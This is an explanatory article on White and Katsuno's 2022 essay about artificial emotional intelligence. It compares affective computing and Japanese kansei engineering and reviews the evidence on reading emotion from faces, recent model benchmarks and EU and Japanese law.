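# White and Katsuno's "Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West"

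## The essay, its authors and its question

*Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022) is an essay by the anthropologist Daniel White and the media scholar Hirofumi Katsuno about machines that detect, display or record human feeling, such as software that infers a viewer's mood from the face or a pet robot that responds to stroking. Anyone who builds such a machine has to start from some idea of what an emotion is. White and Katsuno compare two engineering fields that started from different ideas. Affective computing grew up in North America and Europe in the 1990s. Japanese researchers developed kansei engineering in the 1980s and named it after a Japanese word for sensibility. White and Katsuno argue against explaining the difference between the fields by a contrast between "East" and "West".

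Internet Policy Review, a journal on internet regulation, published the essay on 11 February 2022. White is the first author, which is easy to get wrong because Katsuno is listed first on several of their other joint works, including a 2023 book chapter on nearly the same subject.

### The authors and the special section

When the essay appeared, White was a senior research associate in social anthropology at the University of Cambridge, according to Internet Policy Review's author note *Daniel White*. The publisher's note to White, Cook and De Antoni's *Affect as Cultural Critique* (2026) lists him as an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Katsuno was an associate professor at Doshisha University in Kyoto and became a full professor there in April 2024. The university's profile *KATSUNO Hirofumi* also lists him as a visiting scholar at the Leverhulme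 Centre from April 2021 to March 2022, so he held a post at White's university when the essay came out. Both men had earlier worked at Freie Universität Berlin, where Katsuno took part in *Emotional Machines*, a project on technology and intimacy in Japan funded by the European Research Council.

White and Katsuno do joint fieldwork, under the name Model Emotion, on the companies and engineers who make emotional robots in Japan. In *Feeling Futures of Diversity in Japan* (Anthropology News, 2023), White writes that the project's guiding question is how modelling emotion in machines changes the way people express emotion in society at large. In 2019 the two also presented a paper on cultural anthropology and emotion modelling to engineers at the main international conference on affective computing.

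The essay belongs to a special section on "Concepts of the digital society". Katzenbach and Bächle (2019) introduced the section in *Defining concepts of the digital society*, and its first articles covered algorithmic governance, datafication, the filter bubble, platformisation and privacy. The two editors thought that researchers, companies and policymakers were coining too many catchy terms, and they wanted short articles tracing where a term came from, how people use it and whether it describes anything new. They conceded that the first articles offered "predominantly Western perspectives" and invited authors to take contrary positions. White and Katsuno's essay fits that invitation better than it fits the section's title, because they say outright that they do not want to fix a definition of artificial emotional intelligence that would hold everywhere.

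### What the term covers

White and Katsuno ask, "What do emotions become when transcribed into digital platforms?" They suspect that the meaning of an emotion changes when engineers convert it into something a machine can process, and they want to find where in the conversion this happens. In the abstract of a later lecture at Simon Fraser University, *The Automaton of Affect in Japanese Robotics*, White breaks the process into three stages: formulating a theory of a feeling, modeling that theory in a machine, and using the machine to collect data and interpret how people behave.

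White and Katsuno take their working definition from the media scholar Andrew McStay, whose 2018 book *Emotional AI* describes artificial emotional intelligence as the "capacity to see, read, listen, feel, classify and learn about emotional life". The inputs McStay lists include words, images, facial expressions, gaze direction, gestures, voice, heart rate, body temperature, breathing and the electrical properties of the skin.

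White and Katsuno call McStay's definition a starting point and widen it. His verbs mostly describe a machine taking something in, whereas their definition also covers machines that perform emotion, as a robot does when it appears pleased. More importantly, they treat artificial emotional intelligence as a social process as well as a technical function. Engineers build their assumptions about what emotions are into code and hardware, which makes some theories of emotion operational and leaves others out. A definition that lists only capacities would miss this, because it presupposes agreement about what the machine is seeing or classifying. White and Katsuno also point out that groups of people differ in how they approach the machines.

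White and Katsuno apply the term "artificial emotional intelligence" to technologies that engineers or users judge to have emotional capacities. They can do so without deciding whether the judgement is true or whether a machine feels anything, but the term is rather loose as a result, even in their own work. In *Haptic Creatures*, a book chapter of December 2021, they distinguished emotionally intelligent robots from "haptic creatures", which comfort people through touch and movement without simulating human emotion, and placed the furry Japanese robot LOVOT in the second group. Two months later, their essay opened with LOVOT as an example of artificial emotional intelligence.

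### Datafication and digitisation

Datafication is one of two terms that describe how a feeling gets into a machine. White and Katsuno take their definition from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's *Big Data* (2013), where it means putting something into a "quantified format so it can be tabulated and analyzed". In one example, the engineer Koshimizu Shigeomi collected pressure readings from 360 points on a car seat and used them to turn the way each driver sat into a digital code that a computer could compare with others.

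Digitisation is the narrower step of turning analogue information into a form that computers can read. Datafication can happen without it, as in the essay's other example, Matthew Maury, a US Navy officer who changed marine navigation in the mid-nineteenth century by cataloguing sailing data. A patient who rates her sadness from one to ten in a notebook has also datafied it. Digitisation adds speed and scale, because software can then collect and sort millions of people's ratings without anyone reading them.

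White and Katsuno find the definition clear but inadequate for emotion. Engineers in Kyoto and Boston will read a car seat's pressure gauge the same way because pressure has an agreed unit. Sadness has no such unit, so before anyone can measure it, somebody must decide what counts as sadness and which bodily sign will represent it. White and Katsuno follow Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry, who wrote the special section's article on datafication, in arguing that the process has social consequences because it turns human life into a continual source of data. Mejias and Couldry also describe large-scale data extraction, mostly by Western companies, as a form of colonialism, but White and Katsuno leave that charge aside and focus on the choice of theory.

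### The argument, step by step

The essay is only a few pages long and does not number its claims, but they form a sequence in which each depends on the ones before it.

1. People differ over what emotions are. They also differ over how emotions work, why they matter and even how they physically feel. White and Katsuno appeal here to "the ethnographic record", though they describe no particular emotion from it. White and De Antoni (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Affect*, give examples of the kind the point needs: *song*, a word for justified anger among the people of Ifaluk, an atoll in the Pacific, and *han*, a Korean word for a mixture of sadness and grief.

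2. A machine needs one specified model. White and Katsuno quote the computer scientists Ruth Aylett and Ana Paiva, who observed in 2012 that many psychological theories are unusable on a computer as they stand, because a programmer must first turn qualitative relationships into quantities. Computer scientists therefore tend to pick theories that are already specific, or that they can easily make so.

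3. Commercial incentives favour universal models. Manufacturers see profit in emotional data, consumers like to track themselves, and researchers can build careers on automating the detection of emotion. The psychologist Paul Ekman's theory, on which a few basic emotions show in the same facial expressions everywhere, suits these purposes well.

4. Japan offers another engineering tradition. Researchers in kansei engineering have paid more attention to what a particular person feels in dealing with a particular object and setting.

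5. That tradition is no "Eastern" counterpart to a "Western" one. Several Japanese robots draw on Ekman's categories, and Japanese researchers disagree among themselves about what kansei means. Some of them also present it as uniquely Japanese, a habit that White and Katsuno record without adopting.

6. The concept of culture itself therefore needs diversifying. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod argued in 1991 that talk of "cultures" tends to separate groups of people and rank them, and she urged her colleagues to write against it. White and Katsuno want to keep the word but use it more finely, so that it can register differences within one country, one research field or even one robot.

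The weakest step in the argument is from the need for a specified model to the preference for a universal one. A model can be fully specified without being universal. An engineer could write one set of rules for users in Osaka and another for users in Ohio. In an interview for the podcast *Is Robot Empathy a Trap?* (SAPIENS, 2018), White explained the step by saying that engineers take the simplest available theories, which usually treat emotions as the same across cultures. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on the present state of psychology, which could change. The commercial point would support the step better if White and Katsuno could show a company choosing a universal model because one product for all markets costs less than many, but they document no such case. They describe an incentive to automate, and a firm might also make money from automated systems tuned to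 different populations.

White made another point in the same interview that deserves more room than the essay gives it. A machine with six categories of emotion can record only joy, sadness, anger, surprise, fear or disgust, whatever its users feel, so people in different places may look more alike in the data than they are. If White is right, a poor choice of theory will be hard to detect from the machine's output.

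The fourth and fifth steps are also in some tension. To show that Japan offers an alternative, White and Katsuno have to describe Japanese engineering as different, and they acknowledge that they set up the familiar East–West comparison in order to think beyond it. At one point, however, they infer the habits of Japan's engineers from its vocabulary, which comes close to the kind of cultural explanation they warn against elsewhere in the essay. They write that the English term "artificial intelligence", together with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, tied intelligence to thought, while the Japanese words *chinō* (intelligence) and *kokoro* (mind) both evoke the heart as much as the brain. They argue that this is why research in Japan had long joined intelligence to emotion, and why it so often went along with building humanoid robots, since an intelligence that feels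 seemed to need a body. Their source for the point about the words is a chapter of their own, then forthcoming.

### What the essay rests on

Most of the essay's evidence is published text. White and Katsuno read the founding papers of affective computing, by Rosalind Picard, and of kansei engineering, by Mitsuo Nagamachi. They also read a 2005 report by the Science Council of Japan and individual researchers' definitions of kansei. Their information about the machines comes largely from the manufacturers.

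Fieldwork appears in only a couple of passages. Staff at Groove X, which makes LOVOT, told White and Katsuno that the company had not yet activated the robot's function for recognising facial expressions. The other passage is a general observation that some kansei engineering researchers tended to contrast a Japanese concern for emotion and heart with Western intellectualism and rationality. White and Katsuno do not say how many researchers spoke this way, or where, and they quote none of them. More fieldwork lay behind the essay than appears in it. In the 2021 conference paper *Love X Robot*, for instance, White drew on research at Groove X to describe moments when anthropologist and engineer felt differently about the same robot.

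White and Katsuno also work closely with some of the people they study. RISTEX, a Japanese public body that supports research on technology and society, helped fund the essay. Katsuno's profile lists a RISTEX project from 2020 to 2023, with the legal scholar Inatani Tatsuhiko and others, on how the law should distribute responsibility in a "multi-species society". White's 2023 article presents Inatani as an advocate of legal codes under which humans and robots could live together. Such ties are fairly common in anthropology, where access depends on collaboration, and the essay does not promote robots.

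The essay contains no experiment or survey, and no accounts from people who live with the machines. White and Katsuno do not test whether emotion-reading software makes more mistakes with Japanese faces than with American ones, or compare how well products from the two traditions work. They also propose no policy. The texts they cite are good evidence that engineers choose among theories of emotion and could have chosen differently, but much weaker evidence of how often the choice does harm, or to whom.

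White and Katsuno's richer ethnography is in their other work, beginning with *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (2021), a study of Buddhist memorial services for robot pets. In 2023 they published an article on an android bodhisattva and the chapter "Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan", and in 2025 they contributed a chapter on Western and Buddhist psychological models of emotion to Ericka Johnson's collection *How That Robot Made Me Feel*. White's most recent book, the 2026 volume with Emma Cook and Andrea De Antoni, turns from robots to how anthropologists might use feeling itself as a research method.

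## Affective computing: reading emotion from the face and body

In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rosalind Picard proposed that computers should recognise human emotion, express emotion and perhaps one day "have emotions" themselves. She put most of her effort into the first two aims. One of her examples is a computerised piano teacher that sets harder exercises while the pupil seems interested and slows down at signs of frustration. She also thought that emotion might help computers make decisions, because patients with frontal-lobe damage who feel too little emotion can spend a very long time on decisions that other people make easily.

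Picard treated a person's emotional state as hidden, so that a computer could not observe it, and distinguished it from its expression, such as a tense voice or a clammy hand, which helps other people guess at the state. One of the models she proposed, the hidden Markov model, depends on this distinction. It represents a person as in one of a few states at any moment, such as interest, joy or distress, and assigns a probability to each move from one state to another. For each state, it also assigns probabilities to what a sensor might pick up, such as a rise in the pitch of the voice. The computer receives only the sensor readings and calculates which sequence of states would best explain them.

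Engineers could train such a model on one person's data, in which case, Picard wrote, "the problem of universal categories does not arise". She borrowed the point from speech recognition, where a computer that understands only its owner is still useful. White and Katsuno describe affective computing mainly through its universal models and do not mention this part of the founding paper. Picard's proposal counts against their inference from a specified model to a universal one, since her model is fully specified and can fit a single person. However, she recommended that computers start with a small set of discrete emotions to make recognition easier, and she reported that most attempts to read facial expressions already relied on Paul Ekman's work.

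### From camera image to emotion label

Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, in 1978. It breaks a facial expression into numbered action units, each corresponding to the visible movement of a muscle or group of muscles. Human coders train for weeks to use it. A typical facial emotion reader automates their work. It finds the face in a camera image and places landmarks on it, at points such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids. It estimates which action units are present from the landmarks and the folds of the skin. It then goes beyond coding by matching the combination to an emotion and attaching a confidence score. Many newer systems use one neural network to go from image to label without reporting action units.

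Suppose a woman smiles at a webcam. The software records the corners of her mouth moving up and outwards as action unit 12, the lip-corner puller, and her cheeks rising under her eyes as action unit 6, the cheek raiser. In EMFACS, a companion scheme that links action units to emotions, the two together mean happiness, so the program might return "happiness, 0.94".

Everything up to the action units describes her face, and a trained coder could check it against the picture. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) stresses that FACS codes movements without assuming that they express emotion. The system infers happiness only when it applies the label, and the woman may be greeting a difficult customer. The score of 0.94 reflects how closely her face resembles faces that people labelled happy in the training data, which is different from a 94 per cent chance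 that she is happy.

Errors also occur in the earlier stages. Barrett and colleagues report that automated coding agrees with expert coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed, frontal faces. In a 2017 contest that used less controlled images, the accuracy of 38 algorithms fell below 83 per cent. Their F1 score, which combines the share of action units a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was below 0.65 on a scale from zero to one.

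Body sensors also measure physical signs from which emotion has to be inferred. Empatica, a company Picard co-founded, makes wristbands that measure skin conductance and variation in heart rate as signs of anxiety. But Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies a single emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

Companies have sold emotion labels with more certainty than this evidence supports. Microsoft's Emotion API returned a confidence score for each of eight categories, including contempt and "neutral", and the company's website described the emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022, four months after White and Katsuno's essay appeared, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature.

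### Why Ekman's theory spread

White and Katsuno attribute the spread of Ekman's theory to a preference for theories that are easy to specify, an idea they take from Aylett and Paiva's *Computational Modelling of Culture and Affect* (2012). The FACS manual, more than 500 pages long in its second edition, gave programmers a systematic procedure for coding a face. According to White and Katsuno, Ekman's wider model of the emotions spread with it.

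Aylett and Paiva, however, were writing about a different kind of program. Their article concerns animated characters, first in FearNot!, an anti-bullying application, and then in ORIENT, an application about cultural sensitivity. Such characters need a model that generates emotions from events. In *The Sciences of the Artificial Emotions*, a published commentary on the article, Gratch observed that most computational models of emotion draw on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event, including whether it matters to them and whether they can cope with it. Programmers have coded appraisal theory many times. The need for specific models therefore explains why programmers reject vague theories, but it cannot by itself explain why engineers building face-reading systems settled on Ekman.

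The article also shows that programmers can code cultural variation, as Aylett and Paiva did with their characters. Gratch doubted that it belonged in the code. He cited a finding that Americans who are offered a free pen tend to choose the rarest colour, while Japanese people tend to choose the most common. When later experimenters let people choose anonymously, the Asian participants chose as the Americans did, so the earlier difference probably reflected what people expected others to think of them. On Gratch's view, a programmer could write one set of rules for everybody and let people's surroundings produce the cultural differences. White and Katsuno do not consider this possibility.

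The theory's standing in psychology probably mattered at least as much as its ease of coding. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a systematic review of 55 consumer studies, notes that FACS contains no emotion labels. Engineers could therefore have used it without the six emotions, but they adopted both, at a time when basic emotion theory was the leading account of facial expression. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on how people produce expressions, says the theory dominated emotion research for decades. Barrett and colleagues cite a database search that returned over 700 entries for "facial expression" combined with the six standard emotions, but fewer than 70 when it was combined with a list that included love, shame and guilt. An engineer looking for labelled faces would have found far more for anger than for shame. Gratch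 complained that modellers had an "unhealthy reverence for psychological theory", which suggests they did not choose theories for convenience alone.

White and Katsuno offer no evidence to show whether engineers adopted Ekman's theory because it was easy to code or because they were following psychology, and each cause probably strengthened the other. The difference matters in practice because engineers who chose the theory for its ease of coding would have little reason to give it up when psychologists began to doubt it, while engineers who were following psychology might change course with the field.

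### Ekman's categories in Japanese robots

Ekman's influence in Japan is older than the term "affective computing". In 1994, a year before Picard's report, Kobayashi Hiroshi and colleagues published a study of a Face Robot that displayed six basic emotions. White and Katsuno also name Fujisoft's conversation robot Palro, Sony's robot dog AIBO, and Pepper, which SoftBank announced in 2014 as the first personal robot that reads emotions. They cite only the manufacturers' announcements and websites for these three robots.

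AIBO is the best documented of the three, because White and Katsuno describe its design in their 2021 study of memorial services for robot pets. Sony's engineers began with an "affective engine" based on Ekman's universal model of emotion. They then added the ability to learn through four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood, so that each dog would acquire a different personality from its owner and surroundings. The scientific objection to emotion reading applies less to AIBO, which can display joy without inferring what its owner feels, than to Pepper, which reads its users' emotions.

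These cases don't fit neatly into the division that Sabanovic (2010) drew between Western and Japanese design. Sabanovic linked neutral robot faces to Noh theatre, in which the audience interprets a still face from the situation, and more explicit expressions to Western ideas of an independent self. Some Japanese robots may fit that description, but the Face Robot does not, because its makers built it to show six distinct expressions.

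### The evidence on faces and feelings

White and Katsuno draw their scientific criticism mainly from Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University. In a 2019 review, she and four colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they deny that this is enough to infer an emotion from a face. People express the same emotion in many ways, the same facial movement can accompany several emotions, and researchers haven't documented the effects of context and culture well enough to generalise.

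Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, with Barrett as senior author, tested the idea in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021). They used 604 published photographs of actors responding to written scenarios, such as one in which a biker comes out of a bar as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the faces. Three certified coders identified the action units by hand because software had systematically miscoded some of them.

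The team then compared each face with the expression that basic emotion theory predicts. The match score is twice the number of action units that the two share, divided by the total number in both. For example, if the theory predicts units 6 and 12 and the face shows 6, 12 and 25, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Le Mau and colleagues counted 0.7 and above as high reliability and 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate. No emotion had a high median score. Happiness scored 0.50, and fear and surprise 0.44. Awe scored 0.63, but on only two photographs, and the other nine emotions fell below 0.4. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls came from other scenarios, so a program that classified every scowl as anger would have missed most of the anger and often found it where there was none.

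In one group of photographs, the actors consistently made the smile from the webcam example (units 6, 7 and 12), but their scenarios evoked different emotions, including happiness, interest, pride and surprise. When other volunteers judged the face and scenario together, the scenario influenced their ratings more than the face did. Their ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone.

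Le Mau and colleagues' study is good evidence for White and Katsuno's statement that such technologies record visible signs and not feelings. It does not show that cultures differ, because the actors all worked in an English-speaking North American setting and the raters were in the United States. If anything, it suggests that a separate model for each culture would not be enough, because the variation was already large within one culture. The photographs were also still and posed, so they leave out the timing of an expression, which may carry information.

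Defenders of basic emotion theory read the wider evidence differently. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined earlier studies and concluded that emotions had no meaningful link to their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that the same data show a link up to one and a half times as strong as the average effect in social psychology. They added that the link would look stronger still if the analysis had included studies that follow the same person through several emotions. Other defenders have changed the theory. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, posture and touch.

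Large-scale evidence also points to similarity across cultures. Cowen and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2020) reprinted in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to examine 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that the links between 16 types of expression and their social settings, such as weddings or sports, were about 70 per cent the same across 12 world regions. This is strong evidence against the view that expressions are purely local. It does not show that software can read emotion, however, because the videos contain no record of what anyone felt.

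Much of the dispute is about how strong the link between emotion and expression has to be. Le Mau and colleagues cite pooled evidence of an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its predicted expression. Witkower, Rule and Tracy are right that this is respectable for a finding in social psychology. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, which is far too little for a machine to judge an individual traveller or job applicant.

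### What newer models change

Multimodal models, which process images as well as text, can name the emotion in a photograph without special training. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best of them labelled over 60 per cent of faces correctly, but only about half on the harder collections. Most recognised happiness more than 80 per cent of the time but almost never recognised contempt. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

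Benchmarks from 2026 compare cultures more directly, though mostly with text and non-facial images. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), models did better in English and Spanish than in Chinese, Japanese or Swahili. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026), six language models took on personas from 15 countries and attributed emotions to written descriptions. They were reliable on joy and fear but had trouble with shame, guilt and disgust. The writer's country affected the difficulty more than the persona's country did. *ArtECulture* (2026), which tests how models interpret images for Chinese, Arabic and English audiences, also found large imbalances that the language of the prompt did not fully explain. Giving the models cultural knowledge raised accuracy without retraining, while asking them to reason step by step added only 0.74 points overall and made the Arabic results worse.

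These results weaken one part of White and Katsuno's case. An engineer no longer has to write out a theory of emotion before a machine can use one, and a general model can take account of a situation or a culture if someone describes it. The objection about categories still holds, because the researchers score answers against fixed lists of emotions, and those lists reflect a theory even when nobody has programmed one into the model. Accuracy also means agreement with people's labels, so a perfect score on a set of labelled faces would not answer Barrett's question about what the people in them felt.

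### The law on emotion recognition

White and Katsuno mention several uses of the technology outside the laboratory. Affectiva, another company from Picard's laboratory, records the faces of willing viewers to tell advertisers how people respond to a video. Empatica's wristbands also help detect epileptic seizures. Security staff at American airports screened passengers by their facial expressions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The most controversial case is iBorderCtrl, an EU border trial in which an avatar questioned travellers while software analysed their "micro-gestures" for signs of lying.

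Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as the face or voice, so it doesn't cover software that judges the mood of an employee's email from the words alone. The Commission also reads the exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot defend general monitoring for stress or burnout as a safety measure.

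The lawmakers' reasons are close to Barrett's. In recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble, they express serious concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition and note that expressions vary across cultures, across situations and even within one person. They then list the same three shortcomings, in the same order, as Barrett and colleagues did in 2019: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

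In *Feeling Machines*, a position paper on emotional AI, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) consider the Act well equipped for the field's risks. That seems generous, because the ban covers few of the essay's examples. Affectiva may still test advertisements on consenting viewers, and detecting a seizure is a medical use. A lie detector at the border is not banned but counts as high-risk under the Act, which means extra duties for its makers and users.

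White and Katsuno proposed none of these rules. Their essay came out ten months after the Commission published its first draft of the Act, which they do not discuss. That draft did not ban inferring emotions at work or school.

Japan's 2025 AI law is a framework act to promote the development and use of AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and allows the government to investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it bans no type of system and carries no penalties. It has no provision on emotion recognition, so a Japanese employer who wants to read workers' emotions from their faces has to follow more general law, such as the rules on personal data.

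## Kansei engineering: designing products around feeling

*Innovations of Kansei Engineering*, by Nagamachi and Lokman, traces the field to around 1970, when Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University was regularly visiting Japanese manufacturers, which were mass-producing goods for a booming economy. He expected people to stop buying once they had enough goods, and thought that only products designed around their feelings would then sell. Nagamachi called his programme *jōcho kōgaku*, or emotional engineering, and renamed it kansei engineering in 1988. According to Lévy (2013), in *Beyond Kansei Engineering*, the president of Mazda had already used that phrase in a 1986 appearance at the University of Michigan.

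White and Katsuno date the field's rise to the mid-1980s and give a more technical reason for it. Ergonomics, the study of fitting products to people, had served mass production by treating human bodies as much alike. Researchers wanted a kind of engineering that could respond to the varied sensibilities of individual customers. This concern became part of national manufacturing policy, and in 1991 a national project began developing simple, quantitative measurements of sensory experience. Kansei engineers still used standard bodies to some extent. For a system that designs dresses, Nagamachi's team took 51 measurements from each of about 400 female students, found that three of the measurements predicted the rest, and sorted the students into ten body types.

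### Where the word comes from

White and Katsuno write that *kansei* was originally a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*. According to Lévy's history, Nishi Amane used it for "sensibility" in 1878 while translating Joseph Haven's *Mental Philosophy*. Haven described sensibility as "the faculty of feeling", and Nishi translated this literally, with *kan* for feeling and *sei* for faculty. In 1930, Lévy writes, Amano Teiyu used *kansei* in his translation of the *Critique of Pure Reason* for *Sinnlichkeit*, Kant's term for the capacity to receive impressions through the senses.

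"Originally" is slightly too strong, because Lévy also cites a 1687 book that describes kansei as a virtue of *waka*, a form of Japanese poetry. The word is older than the translations, but its academic meaning came through them. This weakens some researchers' claim that kansei is a purely Japanese concept, though the concept could still have developed in Japan after it was borrowed. Lévy wants designers to draw on the philosopher Nishida Kitarō, who held that a person and the world shape each other through action. But he concedes that Nishida never focused on kansei, and notes that Nishida is often credited with introducing phenomenology, a European school of philosophy, to Japan.

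White and Katsuno report that some academics saw the decision to leave "kansei" untranslated as self-Orientalising. Nagamachi and Lokman give a more mundane reason for it, that the nearest English phrase, "psychological feeling", caused more confusion than the Japanese word.

### The method, from feeling words to a front door

Nagamachi (1996), in *Kansei Engineering and Its Applications*, defines the field as a technology for translating a consumer's feeling about a product into elements of its design. The best-known example is the Mazda MX-5 sports car, whose engineers wanted drivers to feel at one with it. Nagamachi and Lokman describe the procedure more fully for an aluminium front door, which the team studied with the manufacturer Tateyama Aluminum Industry.

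Once the team had chosen the product, marketing staff and designers collected words that people might use to describe such doors and narrowed them down to 40 pairs. The team gathered 82 slides of doors, including other makers' models, and asked 77 people to rate them on scales formed by the word pairs, such as "simple" to "ornate". The team also coded every door by its features, such as colour, frame and whether it had a lattice. Nagamachi and Lokman consider this coding the most important step, because no later calculation can correct a bad classification.

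The next step is a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each feature contributes to the ratings. Kansei engineers often use a version called Quantification Theory Type I. It is a linear model built from dummy variables, which equal 1 if a product has a certain feature and 0 if it does not:

yᵢ = b₀ + Σⱼ Σₖ bⱼₖ xᵢⱼₖ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the average rating of product i on one pair of words. The dummy variable xᵢⱼₖ is 1 if product i has version k of feature j, for example grey as its colour. The coefficient bⱼₖ is how much this version adds to the rating, compared with a baseline version of the same feature. The constant b₀ is the predicted rating of a product with every baseline version, and the error eᵢ is the actual rating minus the predicted one. The engineer chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors, and repeats the calculation for every pair of words.

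The following numbers are invented. Suppose doors differ only in colour and lattice, and people rate them from 1 (ornate) to 5 (simple).

| Door | Average rating | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, crossed lattice | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Grey, crossed lattice | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Brown, no lattice | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Grey, no lattice | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The best-fitting model predicts a simplicity score of 2.3, plus 0.6 if the door is grey and 1.6 if it has no lattice. A designer who wants a simple-looking door should therefore remove the lattice before considering the colour.

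Real doors vary in many more ways. The example features that Nagamachi and Lokman list allow over 30,000 combinations even before counting colour, so the regression is useful mainly for predicting how people would rate doors that nobody has built. For "simple", the analysis pointed to a grey single door, flat and vertically long, with two bars dividing the glass. A designer soon produced a drawing based on this information.

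Such predictions assume that each feature contributes separately. If grey looked simple on a plain door but drab on a carved one, the model could not capture the difference. This assumption is hard to reconcile with Nagamachi and Lokman's own description of kansei as a whole with "indistinct boundaries" rather than a mosaic. Small samples are another problem. In a study of car interiors, 41 people rated 20 small cars on 100 scales, while the designers coded 224 categories of feature. Twenty cars are too few to separate the effects of 224 categories, however many people rate them. The team did build a check for overlapping features into the software, and limited the final system to interior dimensions and four related feelings, such as spaciousness and tightness.

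The choice of raters matters more for White and Katsuno's argument. Interior coordinators and designers rated the doors, and people who worked in car manufacturing rated the cars. A customer who asks the system for a simple door gets a door based on what these professionals, on average, found simple, which falls short of responding to individual sensibilities. Nagamachi and Lokman report that the designers found the information helpful, but they report no test of whether buyers saw the new door as simple.

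Answering the questionnaires is also laborious. Anyone who rated all 82 doors on all 40 scales would have made 3,280 judgements. Creating the questionnaires takes a lot of time too. *Limits of Kansei* (Bongard-Blanchy, Bouchard and Aoussat, 2013) lists this among the method's limitations, along with its concentration on colour and form.

### How the definitions of kansei changed

White and Katsuno argue that researchers gradually came to define kansei as something that arises between a person and an environment. In 1996, Shimizu Yoshio defined it as an ability to extract information from the outside world and transmit information back. In 2001, Kuwako Toshio called it the ability to perceive space and the body comprehensively. In 2016, Shimizu added that culture nurtures it.

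Harada Akira's survey of kansei researchers fits this development less well. White and Katsuno list its five themes:

- subjective action that people cannot explain;
- cognition that draws on knowledge and experience as well as inborn nature;
- interaction between intuition and intellect;
- intuitive response to qualities such as beauty and pleasure, and evaluation of them;
- the mind's creation of images.

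They think these themes show an interest in how person, object and environment influence one another, but most of the themes describe what happens inside a person. Harada seems to have understood them that way too, since Lévy reports that Harada described kansei as an "internal process" of the brain after analysing definitions from sixty researchers.

White and Katsuno's fullest evidence is the Science Council of Japan's *現代社会における感性工学の役割* (2005), a committee report on the role of kansei engineering in contemporary society. The committee acknowledged that kansei has many meanings and chose to define it as the ability to relate to other people and the environment, exchange information with them and form relationships. Shimizu chaired the committee, and Kuwako and Harada were members. White and Katsuno's four sources therefore come from one circle of colleagues, so their agreement is weaker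 evidence of a shift across the field than it appears.

The committee also had social aims. It hoped that makers and buyers would design goods together through conversation, such as clothes that monitor the wearer's health, and that people would care less about acquiring things and more about exchanging values with one another. These aims differed from Nagamachi's, although the committee also wanted to revive Japanese industry.

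White and Katsuno conclude that kansei engineers connected emotion to changing social and technical settings and not to individual biology, but the committee connected it to both. In its chapter on brain science, the committee calls kansei a higher brain function and infers that researchers can measure it through heart rate, brain waves, blood flow in the brain, and substances in saliva, urine and blood. The committee adds in the same chapter that kansei also builds up across people and generations, as culture and history do.

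Another chapter better supports White and Katsuno's interest in the particular. It describes the work of the computer scientist Kato Toshikazu, who uses kansei to mean the subjective standards by which a person selects and interprets information. Kato's group built software that learned how users sorted pictures and then searched for similar ones. In a test with 1,000 pictures, 74.1 per cent of what it returned was relevant, and it found 68.5 per cent of the relevant pictures. A common method based on colour alone scored about 34 per cent on both measures. Kato's approach is close to Picard's proposal to train a model of emotion on one person's data.

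### How far the contrast with affective computing holds

White and Katsuno note that early kansei devices detected stress from hormones in saliva and from skin temperature, much as affective computing does. They distinguish the two fields by purpose. Kansei engineers took measurements to design things that, in Nagamachi's phrase, "give people comfort and pleasure".

Comfort and pleasure also sell. In *Home applications of Kansei engineering in Japan*, Nagamachi counts over 60 kinds of product that he developed, generally for client companies. This weakens White and Katsuno's argument that commercial incentives favour universal models of emotion. Nagamachi's clients paid for models of how people respond to one kind of door or car, which would be useless for anything else. Companies seem to buy whatever model suits the product, such as a universal one for a product that has to read emotion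 in any face.

Kansei engineers and engineers in affective computing still differ in what they want to know. Kansei engineers typically ask how people feel about a product so they can change it, while engineers in affective computing typically ask what people feel so that a machine can respond to them. Kansei engineers can usually ask people to describe their feelings in words, so they don't need a theory of which facial movements mean anger. Mistakes also affect different people, since a bad kansei model leaves a manufacturer with doors that nobody wants, whereas a bad emotion-recognition system can mislabel a job applicant.

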